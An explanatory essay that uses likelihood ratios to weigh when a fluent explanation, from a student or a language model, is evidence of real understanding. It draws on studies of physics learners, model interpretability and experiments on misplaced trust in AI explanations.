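The odds that something is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If 15 students in a class of 100 understand a law, the odds that a student picked at random understands it are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. If that student then explains the law well, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × *P*(explains well, if they understand) / *P*(explains well, if they do not)

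The fraction on the right is the "likelihood ratio". Suppose 90 per cent of people who understand something can explain it well. If only 9 per cent of people who don't understand it can do the same, the ratio is 10, and a good explanation is strong evidence of understanding. If 72 per cent of them can, the ratio is 1.25, and a good explanation is weak evidence. The evidence is weaker in the second case only because more people can explain the thing well without understanding it.

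Hestenes's figures for Newton's third law show how small the ratio can be. Nearly 80 per cent of students in a university physics course could state the law, but less than 15 per cent fully understood it. If all 15 students in 100 who understood the law could also state it, which is the assumption most favourable to reciting as evidence of understanding, then 65 of the other 85 could state it too, and the ratio is 1 ÷ (65/85), or about 1.3. A teacher who hears a student state the law correctly should raise the probability that the student understands it from 15 to about 19 per cent.

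The calculation combines the share of students who could state the law at the beginning of the course with the share who understood it at the end. Using figures from the same point in the course would probably make the ratio smaller, because more students could presumably state the law by the end. If 90 in 100 could, the ratio would be at most 1.13. With the original figure for stating the law, a looser standard of understanding would raise the ratio, but only to 1.4 even if 30 students in 100 understood the law.

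A question that reciters usually fail gives far stronger evidence of understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of students who understand the law say that the truck and the car push on each other equally hard, as do 20 per cent of the others. The ratio is 4.5, and one right answer raises the probability of understanding from 15 to 44 per cent. A right answer to a second question with the same ratio would raise it to 78 per cent if the answers were independent. In practice they are not quite independent, because one mistaken idea can lead to several right answers.

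When people judge an explanation, they easily overlook how often someone without understanding would give the same one. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI makes this mistake more harmful, because looking convincing is no longer a sign of being true. It cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers who did not know the source of the abstracts mistook 32 per cent of those written by ChatGPT for genuine scientific work.

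### Why explanations are usually good evidence between people

In ordinary life the ratio is often much higher than in Hestenes's physics course, partly because human memory is limited. A student can memorise the sentence an examiner expects, as Feynman's students did, but nobody can memorise a good answer to every question a curious listener might ask. Most people can answer such questions more easily by understanding the subject.

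People also tend to learn explanations while using them. An apprentice electrician hears why a fuse blows while replacing one, and gets corrected when the explanation leads to a mistake. As a result, the abilities to explain and to do the work usually develop together. Queloz and Beckmann's "cross-capacity integration" also requires these abilities to be coordinated, so the electrician's explanation should describe the principle that guides the work.

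Queloz and Beckmann accept that human minds also contain many separate processes. Someone who learned Kepler's laws of planetary motion years ago may remember only disconnected pieces. But when they have to explain the laws to their children, they use pen and paper to revise their account until the pieces fit. In Queloz and Beckmann's view, people repeatedly integrate what they know, often with help from other people and tools, and do so well enough for listeners to rely on it.

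The same habits lead people to treat speech in general as showing how the speaker thinks. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) warn against the resulting belief that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. They distinguish formal competence (getting words and grammar right) from functional competence (using language to reason and act in the world). They judged language models' formal competence in English to be near human level at the time, and their functional competence to be patchy. The distinction is still useful, but it does not separate explaining from applying. Defining a rhyme scheme correctly takes knowledge as well as grammar, and GPT-4o had that knowledge when it gave the definition.

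The reasons for treating a person's good explanation as evidence of understanding are all weaker for a language model. A model trained on a huge amount of text has seen Newton's third law explained in many ways, so it can easily produce a good explanation. Its basic training rewards predicting those texts, not moving trucks or finding faults in circuits. The mechanisms that produce an explanation may also be separate from those that do the task.

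In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, illustrates the worry with an imagined doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations might be persuasive, but patients would trust them less once they learned of this.

However, newer models learn from more than text. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), reasoning models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems in formal subjects such as mathematics. This is a kind of learning through use, so there is reason to expect explaining and doing to be more closely linked in those subjects than in ones where answers can't be checked automatically.

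### From a good explanation to understanding

A person's fluent explanation is weak evidence of understanding if they could have prepared it, and much stronger evidence if it answers an unexpected question, as Collins's answers to the physicists did.

A model's correct definition of a well-known concept is very weak evidence that the model can use the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues found that the seven models they tested defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. If the models fully understood half of the concepts, they would also have defined 88 per cent of the other half correctly, so a correct definition would multiply the odds of understanding by at most 1.13. The same problem arises with any speaker who explains almost everything well, such as a professional actor reading a medical script.

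This is the soundest part of the case that fluent models create an illusion of understanding. It requires only that passing the test is weak evidence of what else a model can do, which could be true even if models understand some things. It doesn't apply to every explanation a model might give. If a student writes a new faulty proof and a model explains exactly where it goes wrong, the model cannot have found that explanation in a textbook. The ratio for such an explanation is likely to be much higher, although nobody seems to have measured it.

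### From no explanation to no understanding

Chick sexers and cyclists show that this inference can fail for practical skills, and it can also fail for reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues describe people with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, who have lost almost all ability to produce or understand language. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Brain scans of healthy people fit this, because the areas that respond when people listen or read do not respond when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems.

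Failing to explain something is stronger evidence that a person doesn't understand it when they also fail a test that needs no words. Many of Lawson's non-experts failed such a test by choosing pictures of bicycles that could not work.

Researchers can also separate what a language model knows from what it says. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank on whether models follow the rules of English grammar. One method showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better. The other compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The models often did better on the second method, which did not require a judgement about grammar. Similarly, most native speakers use the right verb but cannot state the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes the same point about tests of whether a model can work out what other people believe,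 where a model may favour the right ending to a story but be unable to answer in the required format.

These examples mostly concern small models, or models that weren't trained to answer questions. Current models have words for nearly everything, so unlike chick sexers, they seldom lack the vocabulary to explain what they know. If a current model explains a well-documented subject wrongly, that is stronger evidence of a gap in its understanding than a chick sexer's failure to explain would be.

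### From a mismatch to no understanding

People sometimes do something correctly but explain it wrongly. In the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three results was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two sixes with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. The probabilities are about 67, 62 and 60 per cent. Newton calculated correctly that the first was most likely, but he also gave a wrong explanation in words. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the same explanation would give wrong answers for slight variants of the problem. Newton seems to have understood at least part of the problem, because his calculation was sound, but someone who had heard only his explanation would have been right to doubt that he did.

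Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is likewise weak evidence about how well it understands addition. GPT-4o's mistake with the poem is more serious because the model broke a rule it had just stated.

Mancoridis and colleagues take mistakes like GPT-4o's as signs of illusory understanding. Queloz and Beckmann object that the appearance of understanding is not entirely empty, because GPT-4o could state the rule and reject the bad rhyme when asked about it. They compare a language model to a jury in which a new panel arrives each day, reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own, until the last panel has to give one verdict. A wrong verdict might mean that no juror understood the case, or that a juror who did stayed silent, misread the facts, was outvoted or ran out of time.

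Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can go over a sentence internally as many times as researchers allow. It had to fill in the missing word for what was too big in a sentence about somebody who was putting glow sticks into jars and had to get larger jars. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", which makes no sense, but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". A researcher who had stopped early might have concluded that the model could not work out such sentences, when it only needed more time.

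If this defence can explain away every failure by saying that the model has a competence it didn't show, the claim that the model understands becomes very hard to refute. Queloz and Beckmann avoid this problem by saying that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case only if a sound mechanism has responded to the case correctly and controls the output. By that standard, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft".

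The two sides therefore disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since both hold that GPT-4o's definition was a bad guide to its poem. Queloz and Beckmann add a distinction between how deep a model's understanding is and how strongly that understanding governs what the model does.

### From success to understanding

Both people and models can reach a right answer by a poor method. Queloz and Beckmann describe a pupil who solves word problems by adding whenever the text contains "more" and subtracting whenever it contains "less". The pupil may do well on a worksheet but fail when asked how many apples Ben has if "Ann has 5 apples, which is 2 more than Ben."

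Eshuijs and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It classified them reliably, but partly by the actors' names, because some names had appeared mostly in favourable reviews. When the researchers swapped in a name that had appeared in the opposite kind of review, the classification often changed.

A high score therefore does not settle whether to trust a model with an unusual case. A doctor might know that a model gets 95 per cent of the questions in a diagnostic test right. To apply that figure to a new patient, the doctor would have to know whether the patient resembles those in the test, and that may depend on the disease the doctor is trying to identify.

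Researchers have sometimes looked inside a model and found that its success depended on something better than surface cues. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Inside the model, the symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these had activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder. So the model reached its answer through a diagnosis, as a doctor would. This is one prompt in one model, though, and does not show how Claude handles other diseases.

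There is also evidence that neural networks can learn general procedures, not just memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz describe small networks that at first seemed only to memorise their training examples, and much later began to solve new ones. As they did, they became simpler inside, as if a rule had replaced the list of examples. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, days and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

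Solving hard new problems is evidence of understanding that doesn't require looking inside the system. A system may have already seen the answer to a known question, so a correct reply is only modest evidence. New proofs, such as those OpenAI released in October 2026, count heavily against the strongest sceptical position, Quattrociocchi's view that language models can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy with earlier patterns of language. That view may describe how a model justifies its rating of a news source, which Quattrociocchi's team tested, but it is hard to see how it could account for a long proof that a computer has checked line by line.

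A model's success at proving theorems is weak evidence of how well it does other tasks. A person who could prove the same theorems could almost certainly explain the simpler ones to a student and spot a mistake in the student's work, but a model needs to be tested on each of those abilities separately.

### Whether it is fair to judge models differently

Psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the subject, and a cheat may pass without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers consider both possibilities when they study people, but that with language models they readily ask whether a model passed without the underlying ability and seldom ask whether it failed despite having it.

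One of their examples concerns sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in these sentences. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

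*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a related objection to expecting near-perfect scores from a model while overlooking human mistakes. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this habit "anthropofabulation", or judging other creatures and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The examples of the physics students and the shoppers with their stockings help correct that idea.

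Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be real competence. Claude adds in an unusual way, by combining a rough estimate with a last digit. On their view, its competence depends on whether this method works on a wide range of new sums.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects both the claim that models think as people do and the claim that they have no understanding at all. Lin recommends stating which tasks a system can perform reliably, and not taking a fluent style as evidence that it has beliefs or desires. This is sensible advice for someone writing a policy, but it doesn't help a user who must decide whether to trust a single fluent answer without any test results.

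The likelihood ratio shows which double standards are unfair. It is unfair to give people, but not models, a practice round or pen and paper, or to treat a 5 per cent error rate as normal in one and as strong evidence against understanding in the other. But it is fair to draw different conclusions from the same correct explanation if a model without understanding is more likely to produce it than a person without understanding, because the explanation is then weaker evidence that the model understands.

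Nobody knows most of these ratios. Teachers have a rough idea of them for people from long experience. For models, they change with each release, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how well people do on their tasks. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, experience with children, patients or animals will not supply the missing ratios for models.

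### What AI explanations do to their readers

Readers usually respond to how an explanation sounds instead of doing calculations like these, and several experiments have measured the effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions along with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, and they overestimated it when they saw the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

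The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Participants who expected the accuracy of everyday use would therefore have guessed too high, but this does not explain the effect of length. The explanations also left out useful information, because the probability a model gives to its own answer is a fair guide to whether the answer is right. When Steyvers and colleagues made the explanations open with words that matched this probability, such as an admission of uncertainty, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

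Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared different kinds of AI explanation. Participants, who had all finished high school, saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. Few participants could solve the problems themselves, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. There were five groups of about 25 people. Each group saw the answers with a different kind of explanation or with none, and participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

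The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy that Palod and colleagues report. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a person's acceptance should multiply the odds that the answer is right.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
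|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.24 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 1.28 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 1.38 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder conclusion. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and only slightly more of the wrong ones. The group that saw no explanation was the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the explanations helped little, and only arguments on both sides clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Each group made roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few points may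 be due to chance.

The advantage of two-sided arguments makes sense if a persuasive argument is evidence for an answer only to the extent that it would be harder to write if the answer were wrong. A model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, so a single argument gives the reader little evidence. When the model must also argue against the answer, the reader can compare the two arguments and may see which is weaker.

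An explanation can also change how well readers think they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested charts that show which inputs influenced a model's decision. Adding an explanation written by a language model raised readers' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a 5-point scale and their trust by 0.26 points. Trust rose because readers felt they understood better. These ratings don't measure whether people could use the charts.

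An explanation can make people feel that they understand something when they don't. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt that they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. Readers who feel that they understand something have less reason to check it. People are similarly overconfident about how well they understand zippers, but having to explain how one works forces them to find the gaps in their understanding, which reading someone else's explanation does not.

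### Scientists who use AI

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that scientists may be prone to the same error. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) summarises their argument that AI tools promise productivity and objectivity, which can lead researchers to believe they understand more of the world than they do. The range of methods, topics and viewpoints may also narrow unnoticed, because questions that suit the tools crowd out the others.

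Messeri and Crockett were making an argument, not reporting an experiment, and it is not known how common the problem is. Scientists had illusions of understanding long before AI. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* lists nine kinds. In one, people who receive an explanation believe that the person explaining understands the subject well. Scientists who get explanations from a language model may make this mistake about the model, and then feel that they understand the subject themselves.

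*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that scientists can often still comprehend the results AI produces. Its greater concern is the wider community, which has to keep criticising results and pass its understanding on to each new generation of researchers. Archiving the results does neither, just as a library of correct proofs does not produce people who can follow them.

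Some researchers now take precautions against their own false confidence. AI wrote most of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about a method for training neural networks. In the one section they wrote themselves, the researchers explain that AI can make a project look more settled than it is. They checked the theorem statements, the steps each proof relied on and the experimental records by hand, and told the AI to weaken or remove claims that rested on small experiments or incomplete evidence. They also asked specialists to look for claims that went beyond the evidence, since people who wrongly feel they understand their own paper are unlikely to notice such claims.
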